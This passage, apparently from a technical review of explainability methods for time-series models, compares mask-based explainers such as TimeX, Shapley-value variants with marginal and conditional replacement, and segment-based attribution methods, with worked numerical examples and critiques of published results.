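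The sorting uses no class labels, so the dissimilar group may not come from another class, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues concede that the fillers may not contrast strongly enough. Fillers that do contrast strongly are not neutral. A filler typical of survivors is evidence against a prediction of death, so the mask may have to keep extra readings to outweigh it. The highlighted steps can then outnumber those the prediction would need with a neutral filler.

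In the original tests on sums of squares, ContraLSP's recall was 0.97, against 0.88 for extremal masks and 0.67 for Dynamask. When the samples came from two groups with different formulas, the figures were 0.94, 0.83 and 0.51. But the contrast between groups accounted for little of the method's performance on the hidden-state data. Removing the contrastive penalty lowered precision from 0.90 to 0.88, while removing the trend network, which handles smoothing over time, lowered it to 0.77.

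### TimeX and TimeX++

Dynamask starts a new search for every series. TimeX, the method of Queen and colleagues, trains one explainer on a whole data set, and afterwards a single pass produces the scores for a new series. It also tries to avoid feeding off-data inputs to the model. Training works as follows:

1. A generator network reads the series and gives each cell a probability of being kept. These probabilities are the scores.
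2. The method draws a binary mask from them and fills the gaps, either by blocking attention to those positions or with noise that has the mean and variance of the training data at that step.
3. The masked series goes into a copy of the original model, which continues to train on masked inputs. The original model only ever receives complete series.
4. The losses compare pairs of series. If the original model represents two patients similarly, the copy should represent their masked records similarly, and the same applies to the predictions.

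The mask has to be binary because a partial mask can rank steps in the wrong order. Suppose a model predicts a class when step 1 has the highest value. If steps 1 and 2 have the values 10 and 4, mask entries of 0.5 and 0.9 turn these into 5 and 3.6. Step 1 is still the highest, so the prediction doesn't change, but the mask ranks step 2 above step 1. Dynamask and extremal masks both allow such intermediate values during their searches.

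Training a separate copy together with the generator brings a new risk, because the two can develop a private code. Liu, Wang and colleagues give an example in which each series consists of random values of +1 or −1, and the class is 1 if the value at one fixed step is positive and 0 otherwise. A good explanation would highlight that step, but a generator could instead keep a single −1 from anywhere in the series whenever the class is 1, and a single +1 whenever it is 0. A copy trained on such inputs can learn the code and predict perfectly, although the kept value usually comes from an irrelevant step. The shape of the mask can also encode the class, for example if the generator keeps a patch at the start for one class and at the end for the other. This shows that training a copy permits such codes, but it is not evidence that TimeX learned one.

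TimeX++ returns to the original model, which was never trained on masked inputs and so could not learn a code. It adds a network that generates a complete new series from the mask and the full series. The new series should get the same prediction from the original model as the full series does, be distributed like real data, and stay close to a version of the full series in which noise replaces the masked-out steps.

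This solves one problem but creates another, because the network that writes the new series also sees the hidden values. It can copy them, or write a pattern typical of the class, and so preserve the prediction whatever the mask contains. Only the training term that keeps the new series close to the noise-filled version discourages this. When Liu, Wang and colleagues removed that term in a test on heartbeat recordings, a combined measure of precision and recall fell from 0.66 to 0.15, probably because the network then preserved the prediction without help from the mask.

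Both methods also penalise the distance between each cell's probability and a preset value r, set to 0.5 in both papers. Liu, Wang and colleagues derive this penalty from terms that favour selecting few cells and probabilities close to 0 or 1. At r = 0.5, however, the penalty is lowest when every probability is 0.5, so a cell that doesn't affect the other losses will tend to settle at this undecided value. Queen and colleagues advise a lower r if only a few steps carry the signal.

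On the heartbeat recordings, the original combined scores were 0.66 for TimeX++, 0.47 for TimeX and 0.42 for integrated gradients. The steps treated as relevant in that test were the sharp peaks where doctors look for irregular rhythms, but the model may or may not use those peaks. On one artificial data set, integrated gradients and TimeX both scored 0.87. Later comparisons have been less favourable to TimeX++. *TimeSAE* (2026) reports similar figures for TimeX and TimeX++, both on familiar data and when the data set changes. On a deletion test that Jang and colleagues designed, extremal masks, ContraLSP and TimeX++ all scored below integrated gradients. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) extends TimeX++ to produce counterfactuals, which are altered series that would change the prediction.

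### Sufficient and necessary steps

In their standard form, all of these methods look for steps that are sufficient, meaning that the prediction stays the same when those steps are kept and the rest are filled in. Researchers call this the preservation game. The deletion game instead looks for the smallest set of steps whose removal destroys the prediction, which makes them necessary.

The answers differ widely for the lactate alarm. One high hour is enough to keep the alarm on, so the smallest sufficient mask keeps only one hour, which can be any of the three. To switch the alarm off, a mask must remove all three. If the rule instead required high lactate in all three hours, a mask would have to keep all three to preserve the alarm, but removing any one of them would stop it.

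Redundant steps behave like the first rule. Because one minute of heart rate can substitute for the next, a preservation mask can leave most of a decisive half-hour blank. A doctor who sees hour 10 highlighted and hours 11 and 12 blank should not conclude that the model ignored the later hours. If the hours are interchangeable, the smoothness penalty or small differences in value may determine which one is highlighted. Removing the highlighted hour will not change the prediction, so the mask will fail a deletion test even though the highlighted step is sufficient.

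The filler affects both answers. Suppose a model averages five readings, each equal to 10. If the filler is zero, all five readings are needed to keep the output at 10. If the filler copies the nearest kept value, one reading is enough, because every gap is filled with another 10.

Crabbé and van der Schaar optimised their masks for the artificial data to preserve the prediction. For the clinical data, they instead looked for the cells whose alteration shifts the prediction most, then tested the masks by replacing the top-ranked cells and measuring the shift. Their method, Dynamask, scored better than the others, but it was the only one optimised for almost exactly what the test measured.

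Enguehard compared the two games on the hidden-state data. Preservation had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.78, while deletion had 0.35 and 0.86. He attributes the difference to the deletion objective. Because "as far as possible from the original prediction" is a vague target, he trained the deletion masks to bring the prediction close to the output for a series of zeros, which is harder to learn than leaving a prediction unchanged. Redundancy would also produce a difference in this direction, since a deletion mask has to cover every copy of the signal, but it is an unlikely cause here because only one cell at each step determines the label.

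Neither game shows whether a step raises or lowers the prediction, which Enguehard names as a limitation of his method. Plain occlusion does show this if the analyst keeps the sign of the change in the prediction.

Enguehard also masked whole stretches of the records of patients the mortality model had predicted would die. Masking the early hours made little difference, but masking the last 12 hours reversed the prediction for all of these patients, so those hours were necessary as a group. The result doesn't show which of the 12 hours the model needed, or whether any one of them would have been enough on its own.

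## Sharing credit between correlated steps

When any one of three high lactate readings can set off an alarm, occlusion gives none of them any credit, and a preservation mask keeps only one. The Shapley value gives each reading a third of the credit. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. To apply it to a time series, an analyst has to decide what the model receives in place of a missing step. When neighbouring steps are correlated, that decision can determine which step gets the credit.

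### The Shapley value

Suppose the time steps are players who join a team one at a time. Each possible team, or coalition, S has a value v(S), which here is the model's output when it has only the steps in S. A step contributes the amount by which the value changes when it joins. Its Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the players can join:

φ(i) = (1/n!) · Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

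The sum runs over all n! orders of the n steps, and S contains the steps that come before i in each order. In the lactate example, v is 1 if the alarm sounds and 0 if it doesn't, with normal readings replacing those of the hours left out of the set. The first hour to join sets off the alarm, and the other two add nothing. Each hour comes first in a third of the orders, so each gets a credit of 1/3.

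The Shapley value is the only way to divide credit that has all four of the following properties. The credits always add up to the full output minus the value of the empty coalition, which is the completeness property that integrated gradients also has. Steps that contribute equally to every coalition get equal credit. A step that never changes the value gets no credit. If v is the sum of two games, each step's credit for v is the sum of its credits in the two games.

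The last requirement suits models that add up separate effects, but *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out that it is harder to justify for other models. If a model multiplies independent inputs that each have a mean of zero, every input gets the same credit, even if one value is far larger than the rest. The lactate alarm has a similar problem. If the rule required high readings in all three hours, whichever hour was added last would set off the alarm, and each hour would get 1/3, the same credit as when one high reading is enough.

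With n steps there are 2ⁿ coalitions, so exact calculation is possible only for short series. TempShap scores each of 336 cells (24 hours of 14 channels) separately. Zhao and colleagues estimate the scores by replacing every cell with its training mean, then restoring the cells one at a time in a random order and recording how the forecast's squared error changes after each one. They then repeat the process in the reverse order. Each pass takes 337 runs of the model, and for a linear forecaster one pass in each direction gives the exact answer. Because TempShap divides up the squared error, a positive credit means that a cell made the forecast more accurate, not higher. KernelSHAP, a common alternative, runs the model on a random sample of coalitions and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs. The regression coefficients are the estimated credits.

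### TimeSHAP

KernelSHAP alters only the current input, so earlier steps get no credit if an analyst applies it to a recurrent network without changing the hidden state. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) alters the whole sequence instead. To score time steps, it treats each step as one player and replaces all the channels of a missing step with their training averages.

They tested it on a recurrent network that detects when a fraudster has taken over a bank account. Each step is an event: a login, a transaction or a change to the account settings. The median history had about 139 events, and so about 2¹³⁹ coalitions, of which they could afford to sample 32,000. TimeSHAP therefore combines the distant past into a single player, in three steps:

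1. Split the history into the latest event and everything before it, and treat the two parts as the only players.
2. Compute the exact Shapley value of the older part, which requires only four coalitions.
3. If this value is smaller than a chosen tolerance, combine all the older events into one player. Otherwise, move the most recent of them into the newer part and go back to step 2.

With a tolerance of 0.025, the median number of players fell from about 139 to 14, and the share of histories short enough for exact calculation rose from 10 to 58 percent. Across ten repeated runs, the standard deviation of the credits fell from 1.71 to 0.98 times their mean, so the typical spread between runs was still about as large as the credits themselves.

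TimeSHAP's rule for combining older events uses only their total credit. If one old event raised the fraud score by 0.3 and another lowered it by 0.3, the total would be zero. TimeSHAP would then merge them into a single player with no credit, and the map would show neither effect.

On average, the latest event accounted for 41 percent of the score. But in one history of 286 events with a fraud score of 0.84, the latest transaction got only 0.001. A change of account settings four events earlier got 0.48, and the transaction just before the latest one got 0.24. A settings change followed by a login and a transaction is a well-known pattern in stolen accounts, and Bento and colleagues infer that the model had already detected it. The explanation is plausible because it matches what fraud analysts expect, but that match is little evidence that the explanation is faithful to the model. The surprisingly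 high score for one channel, the client's age, has better support, because a later audit found that the model raised more false alarms for older clients.

### Marginal and conditional credit

TimeSHAP's filler is an average of logins, transactions and settings changes, which is not an event that any client could produce. It also ignores the events around the gap. This is a form of marginal replacement, which fills the missing steps without regard to the values of the steps that remain. Conditional replacement fills them with values that are likely given the remaining steps. The two approaches define the value of a coalition S differently:

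- **Marginal:** v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], where x_S holds the actual values of the steps in S and X_rest comes from the data as a whole.
- **Conditional:** v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], the model's average output over series that have those values at the steps in S.

Many papers call these the interventional and observational versions. The two versions give the same credits if the steps are independent, but neighbouring steps in a time series rarely are.

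A two-step example shows the difference. Suppose x1 and x2 both have a mean of zero, and x2 is 0.9 times x1 plus independent noise. The model's output is f = x2, which does not use x1. In the series to be explained, x1 = 2 and x2 = 1.5.

With marginal replacement, knowing only step 1 adds nothing, because the values filled in for step 2 average zero. Knowing step 2 adds 1.5 whether or not step 1 is known, so step 1 gets a credit of 0 and step 2 gets 1.5.

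With conditional replacement, knowing only step 1 gives a value of 1.8, because a first value of 2 makes the expected second value 0.9 × 2. Knowing step 2, with or without step 1, gives 1.5. If step 1 is added first, it contributes 1.8 and step 2 then contributes −0.3, because the actual reading is lower than the value expected from step 1. If step 2 is added first, it contributes 1.5 and step 1 contributes nothing. The averages are 0.9 for step 1 and 0.6 for step 2, so step 1 gets more credit even though the model uses only step 2.

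Marginal credits can be just as odd. Suppose there is no noise, so x2 is exactly 0.9·x1, and take the model f3 = x2 + (x2 − 0.9·x1). Like model B in the first section, f3 has an extra term that is zero on every real series, so its output there equals x2. For a linear model, each marginal credit is the coefficient times the value's distance from its mean. At x1 = 2 and x2 = 1.8, this gives −0.9 × 2 = −1.8 for step 1 and 2 × 1.8 = 3.6 for step 2. Conditional replacement uses only pairs that can occur, and each step determines the other, so each gets half of the 1.8 output, or 0.9.

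| Relation between steps | Model | Marginal credits (step 1, step 2) | Conditional credits (step 1, step 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 = 0.9·x1 + noise | x2 | 0, 1.5 | 0.9, 0.6 |
| x2 = 0.9·x1 exactly | x2 | 0, 1.8 | 0.9, 0.9 |
| x2 = 0.9·x1 exactly | x2 + (x2 − 0.9·x1) | −1.8, 3.6 | 0.9, 0.9 |

In a longer series, conditional replacement can divide the credit among many steps. Suppose a patient's heart rate is always constant within an hour and the network uses only the last minute. Once any minute is known, the values filled in for the others are correct, so the first minute added gets all the credit. Averaged over all orders, each of the 60 minutes gets 1/60, and the heat map is flat. Marginal replacement would give all the credit to the last minute.

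An analyst could use the direction of time to decide how to split the credit. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes an asymmetric version that averages only over orders in which causes join before their effects. If earlier steps always join first, the conditional credits in the first example become 1.8 and −0.3, so step 2 gets credit only for how it differs from what step 1 predicted. If later steps always join first, the credits are 0 and 1.5. Both pairs add up to 1.5, so the order changes only how the credit is split.

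### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal replacement. They argue that a model's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations between the quantities those inputs measure. To find the effect of one input, an analyst should therefore set that input without changing the others. Conditioning on its value changes what the other inputs are likely to be, and so mixes its effect with theirs. In the example with noise, step 1 gets 0.9 only because it carries information about step 2. KernelSHAP's developers defined its credits by conditional replacement and used marginal replacement as a convenient approximation, but Janzing and colleagues think marginal replacement gives the right quantity.

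Their experiments add little to this argument because they used linear models and defined the true credit as the coefficient times the input's distance from its mean. Marginal Shapley values equal this product for a linear model, so conditional values were bound to do worse.

*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) also criticises conditional replacement. Shapley's uniqueness proof applies to the game v and doesn't settle how to turn a model into a game. Under conditional replacement, a variable that the model ignores can still change v through its correlation with other variables, and so receive credit. In a linear model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten variables, conditional replacement gave credit to those seven as well.

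The conditional version also depends heavily on how the analyst estimates the averages. The most direct way is to average the model's output over the training records that match the known values exactly. But if every measurement is unique to its record, one known value identifies the record, and the first variable added to the known set gets all the credit. Sundararajan and Najmi show that every variable then gets the same score, whatever the model does. A series of measurements with several decimal places would therefore get a flat heat map. Accepting near matches avoids the problem, but the credits then change with the definition of "near".

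On the other side, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues object in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) that marginal credits depend on the model's behaviour on inputs that never occur, as with f3. They trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then continued the training with a penalty for relying on the person's sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one on 98.5 percent of the data, yet the marginal credit for sex fell to zero. The conditional credits were similar for both networks. Other inputs can reveal a person's sex, so a network can treat men and women differently without using that input. The marginal credit of zero correctly reflects that the new network had stopped relying on the input, but an auditor would be wrong to take it as a sign of equal treatment.

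Unrealistic inputs can also make an explanation wrong when nobody has tried to hide anything. Frye and colleagues generated records of 20 readings that were normally all near 0 or all near 1. In the outliers, the first five readings were near the opposite value. They trained a detector that found every outlier, so a correct explanation should give those five readings the most credit. Marginal credits failed this test in about a quarter of cases with little noise and two-thirds with the most noise, while conditional credits failed far less often. Marginal credits failed because splicing readings from a record near 0 into a record near 1 creates a new outlier. Explanations of a detector that looks for sensor readings out of line with their neighbours would be vulnerable to the same problem.

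Conditional credits have their own drawback, which is that an engineer can't use them to find out which inputs a particular network relies on. Frye and colleagues prove that as a model approaches the true probabilities, its conditional credits approach a description of which inputs predict the outcome in the data. On data from a survey of drug use, the conditional credits for one model matched the average gains in accuracy from training 1,024 separate models, one for each subset of the ten inputs. These credits are useful to someone studying drug use, but two networks that work quite differently inside get the same credits if they agree on the data.

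In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) conclude that the choice depends on the purpose. They explained a model of loan defaults to imaginary applicants, who then changed their top-ranked features to the average value. The predicted risk fell much further when the features were ranked by marginal credit. But for a linear model like theirs, a feature's marginal credit is the change in the model's score from setting that feature to its average, so the test favours marginal credits by construction. It also assumes that applicants can change one feature without affecting the others.

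Chen and colleagues' other test used gene activity in leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a linear model that tends to use only one gene from each correlated group. Conditional credits recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal credits did, because they also gave credit to genes that the model did not use. But fitting a different linear model, one that shares its weights among correlated genes, could spread marginal credits as well. An analyst who wants to learn about the data can therefore change the model instead of how credit is assigned.

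Kumar and colleagues call the choice between marginal and conditional replacement a "catch-22". Marginal replacement runs the model on inputs it never learned to handle. Conditional replacement requires a separate model of how the inputs are related, and its credits depend on which inputs the analyst includes. Suppose a model multiplies two independent readings, A and B, that each have a mean of zero and a value of 1 in this record. Both methods give each reading a credit of 1/2. If the analyst adds an exact copy of B, which the model ignores, the conditional credits become 2/3 for A and 1/6 for each copy of B. B's total falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although the predictions are the same. Recording one vital sign twice as often could similarly shift credit to the others. Marginal replacement would still give A and B 1/2 each, and the added copy would get zero.

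Chen and colleagues' position seems the most workable for a heat map over a patient's record. Marginal credits suit an engineer who wants to know whether the network uses hour 30, though some of these credits may come from the network's response to impossible records. A doctor who wants to know which hours held information relevant to the prediction is better served by conditional credits, though these may highlight some hours that the network did not use.

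### Filling gaps in a time series

The software's default usually determines this choice. *GRAIL* (2026) reviews several methods that score stretches of a series, including TimeSHAP, and finds that they all use a fixed filler that can make the series unrealistic. Scoring longer stretches doesn't solve this by itself, because grouping steps doesn't fill in the missing ones based on those that remain (*MotionBench-XAI*, 2026). *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series* (2026) says the treatment of missing steps "remains largely heuristic".

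Some newer methods use the recent past to fill the gap. To avoid the sudden jumps that a constant filler causes, *Global Explanations for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting Models via K-Order Markov Approximations* (2026) fits a linear formula that predicts each step from the preceding ones. It fills the gaps in time order, so each filled value helps predict the next. *DynSHAP* (2026), a method for patient survival models, draws each missing value from a similar formula with random noise added.

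Both formulas work forwards only, so a known later step doesn't affect the filler for an earlier one. In the example without noise, removing step 1 and keeping step 2 would therefore still produce impossible pairs. If step 1's filler averages zero, f3 has a value of 3.6 when only step 2 is known. Steps 1 and 2 then get credits of 0 and 1.8 for f3, but 0.9 each for the model x2. The two models agree on all real data, so full conditional replacement would give them the same credits.

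Another option is to train a forecaster that doesn't need fillers. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, trained a transformer called SHAPformer on incomplete inputs, blocking its attention to whatever was missing. It learned to forecast from any subset of its input groups, so the value of a coalition of groups is the model's forecast from those groups alone. On electricity demand in Germany, its error was about 1 percent higher than an ordinary transformer's, and training took much longer.

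SHAPformer's explanations ranked the past week's demand as the most important input. A marginal explanation of the ordinary transformer emphasised the hour of the day and the day of the week and gave past demand much less weight. Correlated inputs would produce this kind of difference, since past demand already reflects the hour and the day, but the two explanations also describe different networks. On artificial data, SHAPformer's credits were close to those Hertel and colleagues computed from the generating formula, except that it undervalued the month. This supports their description of the credits as true to the data. *MotionBench-XAI* points out that credits for a generating formula need not match those for a fitted model.

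### DAG-faithfulness

A stricter standard comes from a July 2026 preprint, *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations*. It represents what a forecaster has learned as a graph, with arrows from input steps to forecast values. An arrow runs from a step to a forecast if the two remain statistically dependent when all the other inputs are known. A heat map becomes a graph of the same kind if every step whose average score exceeds a threshold gets an arrow. The explanation is DAG-faithful if both graphs imply the same independence relations. (DAG stands for directed acyclic graph, a graph whose arrows never form a loop.)

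The preprint reduces this standard to two conditions. On-manifold evaluation, introduced in the first section, requires that models which agree on all realistic data get the same scores. Conditional separation requires a score of zero for any step that is independent of the model's output once the other steps are known.

The preprint tests existing methods on three models with two input steps. Model f1 uses only step 2, which is a multiple of step 1 plus noise. Model f2 uses both steps of the same data. Model f3 runs on data where step 1 determines step 2 exactly. According to the preprint, step 1 should get a score of zero for f1 and f3 and a non-zero score for f2.

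| Method | Score of step 1 for f1 | Score of step 1 for f2 | Score of step 1 for f3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | 0 | not 0 | 0 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
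| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

FIT and WinIT miss the real dependence in f2 despite their learned generators. The preprint still calls them and Dynamask the most promising starting points, because they don't report false dependences. The evidence for this is weak, since a method that always gave step 1 a score of zero would also pass two of the three tests. Dynamask passes all three only because any score above zero counts as an arrow. With a threshold of 0.02, Dynamask would fail on f2, and TS-MULE would pass on f1, where it now fails with a score of 0.01.

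The preprint also presents a theorem that SHAP, the family of methods to which KernelSHAP belongs, is not DAG-faithful in general. According to the proof, which uses a model like f1, step 1 gets a non-zero Shapley value with either marginal or conditional replacement. This is correct for conditional replacement, as the credit of 0.9 in the worked example shows, but wrong for marginal replacement, where the credit is exactly zero. The preprint's own results report 0.00 for KernelSHAP on f1 and mark it as correct.

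The confusion seems to come from the word "marginal". The appendix defines "marginal influence" as the change in the model's expected output when one step's value is known and the others follow their usual relation to it. This is a conditional expectation, which KernelSHAP doesn't compute. The theorem could still hold for marginal SHAP because KernelSHAP does give step 1 a score for f3, but only if f3 is a fair test.

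That is doubtful, because the two steps in f3's data determine each other. Given step 1, step 2 and the forecast are both fixed, so they can't be statistically dependent. The same is true of step 1 and the forecast given step 2. By the preprint's definition, the graph should therefore have no arrows, although the preprint draws one from step 2. Conditional separation would then require zero credit for both steps, even though together they determine the forecast. No Shapley method could give both steps zero, because its credits must add up to the forecast's difference from the average.

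The on-manifold condition doesn't help to choose between the steps either. On these data, a model that outputs x2 and a model that outputs 0.9·x1 always agree, so the condition requires them to get identical scores. A method that satisfies it therefore can't give all the credit to step 2 for the first model and to step 1 for the second.

With even a tiny amount of noise, the arrow that the preprint counts as an error would be correct. Step 2 would no longer determine step 1 exactly, and f3 would depend on the part of step 1 that step 2 leaves uncertain. Minute-by-minute vital signs are close to the noiseless case because each reading nearly determines the next, so an analyst would need a great deal of data to tell a weak arrow from a missing one.

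Conditional separation also brings back the problem that the Shapley value was meant to solve. If each minute of a decisive half-hour is almost redundant given the others, all of them must score near zero. A Shapley value averages what a step adds to every coalition of other steps, so a step can get credit for what it adds when its neighbours are absent. *MinShap* (2026) gives the example of a chain in which each variable is the previous one plus noise and the last variable predicts the outcome. The earlier variables add nothing once the last is known, but they still get positive Shapley values. This is a flaw if the goal is to choose the smallest useful set of inputs, but it is the reason to use Shapley values if the goal is to find where the information was.

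The preprint correctly notes that a heat map, with its single number per step, can't record which other steps were known when a method measured that step's influence. To address this, it proposes a table with an entry for each combination of source channel, target channel and time lag. But it offers no method that meets both conditions and fills in the table, and it calls finding one the central open problem.

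### Impossibility results

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves limits on methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that when a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. People may use such scores to infer how the model would respond to a different input, for example whether a slightly higher blood pressure would raise the predicted risk. For any moderately flexible class of models, these inferences cannot be guaranteed to beat random guessing without strong further assumptions about the training method or the data.

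Kumar and colleagues give a simple example of a score that can mislead in this way. A model with a single input outputs 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. At x = 1 the output is 2, against an average of 0, so the input gets a credit of +2. The output is at its peak there and falls if x moves in either direction, although someone might take the positive credit to mean that raising x further would raise the output. The score correctly measures the difference from the average output, but it doesn't show how a small change in x would affect the output.

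The theorems concern only guarantees, so scores may still be useful for a particular network on typical data. The theorems also don't cover TIMING, which isn't complete, or conditional Shapley values, which aren't linear in this sense because they can give credit to a step that the model ignores. Falling outside the theorems isn't evidence that a method does better. A practical alternative is to run the model on the altered input and observe the response, which answers the question about blood pressure directly.

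*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where a complete ranking puts every pair of inputs in order. The proof relies on the fact that many different models can fit the same data equally well. For example, one training run might produce a network that uses minute 30 of a heart-rate record, and another a network that uses minute 31. A faithful ranking has to change between the two networks, so it isn't stable, while a ranking that stays the same is wrong about at least one of them. The only other option is to leave the two minutes tied, which makes the ranking incomplete.

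This result applies when the ranking has to hold across retrained models. A hospital explaining one fixed network can still rank its time steps faithfully, but it should expect the order of neighbouring minutes to change when the developers retrain the network.

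## Choosing segments instead of single steps

If two neighbouring minutes are almost interchangeable, their relative ranking hardly matters. An analyst can instead score a segment, a run of consecutive time steps that the method removes and restores as one unit. In the previous section, conditional replacement gave each minute of a steady hour of heart rate 1/60 of the credit. Scored as a single segment, the hour gets all of it. Segments also help with occlusion, because removing the three high lactate readings together switches the alarm off, even though occlusion gave each of them a score of zero.

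Segments also reduce computation. Exact Shapley values for 48 hourly readings of one vital sign require 2⁴⁸ coalitions, about 280 trillion, whereas six eight-hour segments require only 64. In *WindowSHAP*, Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues (2023) explained clinical models with 120 hourly steps, and merging every ten hours cut computing time by 80 percent compared with KernelSHAP. Records with many channels can still have too many segments for an exact calculation. For example, 17 channels with six segments each have 102.

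The other reason for grouping time steps is that people can rarely interpret a single reading. A doctor learns little from a heart rate of 96 at 14:07, but can recognize a climb from 80 to 120 over half an hour as significant. *TS-MULE* (Schlegel, Vo and colleagues, 2021) compares time series with images and text, where an explanation can refer to visible patches or whole words. A time series has no ready-made units, so someone has to decide where to divide it.

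### How grouping changes the scores

A segment's score can differ from the sum of its steps' scores. For the alarm that requires high lactate in all three hours, each step has a Shapley value of 1/3. If steps 1 and 2 form one segment and step 3 another, each segment gets 1/2 because the alarm requires both. Splitting the first segment's score equally between its two steps gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Step 3 then looks twice as important as either of the others, although the model is the same.

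The scores differ because grouping steps into segments limits the orders in which they can join. The step that joins last gets the credit, and without segments each step is last in two of the six orders. Steps 1 and 2 are in the same segment and must join together, which rules out the two orders that put step 3 between them. Step 3 is last in two of the remaining four orders, and steps 1 and 2 are last in one each. The score of 1/2 is correct for comparing two stretches of the series, but misleading for comparing step 3 with step 1.

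If a model only adds up separate effects of its steps, and the filler is fixed, a segment's Shapley value is the sum of its steps' values. The boundaries then cannot change the totals, and the only distortion comes from sharing each total equally within the segment. Integrated gradients avoids the problem with totals for every model, because a segment's score can simply be the sum of its steps' scores. For the product x1·x2·x3, with all values at 1 and a baseline of zero, each step gets 1/3 and the first two together get 2/3. The Shapley value of that pair as one segment is 1/2. (TIMING also uses segments, but only to vary the context in which it computes each step's gradient.)

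### Windows of a set length

The simplest choice is to cut the series into windows of equal length, which Nayebi and colleagues call Stationary WindowSHAP. They note that it may explain steps near a window boundary poorly and offer two alternatives.

Sliding WindowSHAP moves one window along the series. At each position, it treats the part of a channel inside the window as one player and everything outside as another. It then divides each window's score by the window's length and scores each step by averaging the results over the windows that contain it.

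Dynamic WindowSHAP starts with the whole series as one window and repeatedly halves every window whose Shapley value exceeds a threshold, until no value exceeds it or the number of windows reaches a maximum. This gives fine detail only where the Shapley values are large. However, the method does not split a window in which an effect of +0.3 cancels one of −0.3. As published, it also does not split windows with large negative values.

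Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2025), in *TSHAP*, also slide a window along a single-channel series. With only two players, the exact Shapley value of a window w takes four runs of the model:

φ(w) = ½ · [f(x) − f(x without w) + f(w alone) − f]

The background is the baseline series. The formula averages what the window adds when everything else is present and when everything else is missing. It skips the cases where only some of the other steps are present, so it is exact only for this two-player game. In the three-step example, a window one step wide gets ½ · (1 − 0 + 0 − 0) = ½ at each position. The three scores sum to 1.5, although the output changed by 1.

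### Cutting where the signal changes

Change-point methods place boundaries where the behaviour of the signal shifts. Binary segmentation tries every possible boundary, keeps the one that leaves the two sides most uniform, and repeats the search within each side. For example, if a patient's heart rate readings are 80, 80, 80, 120, 120, 120, their distances from the median of 100 add up to 120. With a boundary after the third reading, each side has its own median and the total distance drops to zero. Bottom-up segmentation starts with short pieces and merges neighbouring ones. ClaSP trains a classifier at each candidate boundary to tell stretches on the left from stretches on the right, and cuts where the two sides are easiest to tell apart.

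Finding change points is hard in itself. In *TSB-SEG* (2026), a benchmark of segmentation methods, almost every method, including ClaSP, did worse on series with many events, even when given the true number of events.

The methods also take no account of the model, so they can place a boundary at a change that doesn't affect the model's predictions. Worse, if the model responds to the change itself, the boundary splits the evidence. Suppose a network detects the rise from 80 to 120, and removing the readings on either side of the boundary makes the rise disappear. Each segment then gets half of the credit, so the heat map shades all six readings equally and doesn't show where the rise occurs.

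*LIMESegment* (Sivill and Flach, 2022) cuts the series into segments by looking for repetition. It divides the series into short windows, finds each window's closest match elsewhere, and marks a change point where two adjacent windows have different closest matches. It then scores the segments with LIME, which, like KernelSHAP, runs the model on random combinations of segments and takes the scores from a weighted linear fit. LIMESegment replaces the omitted segments with a background signal built from the frequencies that persist through the series. The fit gives more weight to altered series that resemble the original, using a distance that tolerates stretching in time.

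In *InteDisUX*, Tran, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a weakness in the usual settings. Two change points give three segments, which can be on or off in only eight combinations. Because the filler for a given series is always the same, 100 random samples contain at most eight different series. If the model puts them all in the same class, every segment can get a score of zero.

TS-MULE applies LIME to forecasting models and offers six ways to divide the input into segments. One uses windows of equal length, and another uses windows that grow longer towards the end. Schlegel and colleagues say the longer windows put more weight on the latest steps, but these windows also give many recent steps a single shared score. Three further options use the matrix profile, which records how far each stretch of the series is from its closest match. One of these, "slopes", cuts where this distance jumps.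 The last option assigns each value to a level and treats each unbroken run at one level as a segment, so 80, 82, 81, 118, 121 would form two segments if the levels divided at 100.

Schlegel and colleagues replaced the top-ranked steps with zeros and compared how much the forecast error changed with how much it changed when they altered random positions. Equal windows worked well on air-quality inputs of 24 steps. The slopes option did better on traffic inputs of 72 steps, where zeroing its top-ranked steps changed the error 3.4 times as much as random alterations for a convolutional network and 9.3 times as much for a recurrent one. All the longer inputs came from one traffic data set, so the advantage may have more to do with traffic than with length.

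### Fitting segments to patterns or to the model

A shapelet is a short pattern that helps tell classes apart. *SHAPEX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) builds segments around shapelets because ordinary change points may be irrelevant to the classification. The method first learns a small set of shapelets from labelled series. Training favours shapelets that predict the class, closely match some stretch of each series, and differ from one another.

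To explain a new series, ShapeX slides each shapelet along it and measures the match at every step. The steps where a shapelet's relative match exceeds a threshold become its segment, and ShapeX computes a Shapley value for each segment. It removes a segment by replacing it with a straight line between its two ends, which avoids a sudden jump. To save time, it considers only coalitions of segments that connect to the one it is scoring, directly or through others.

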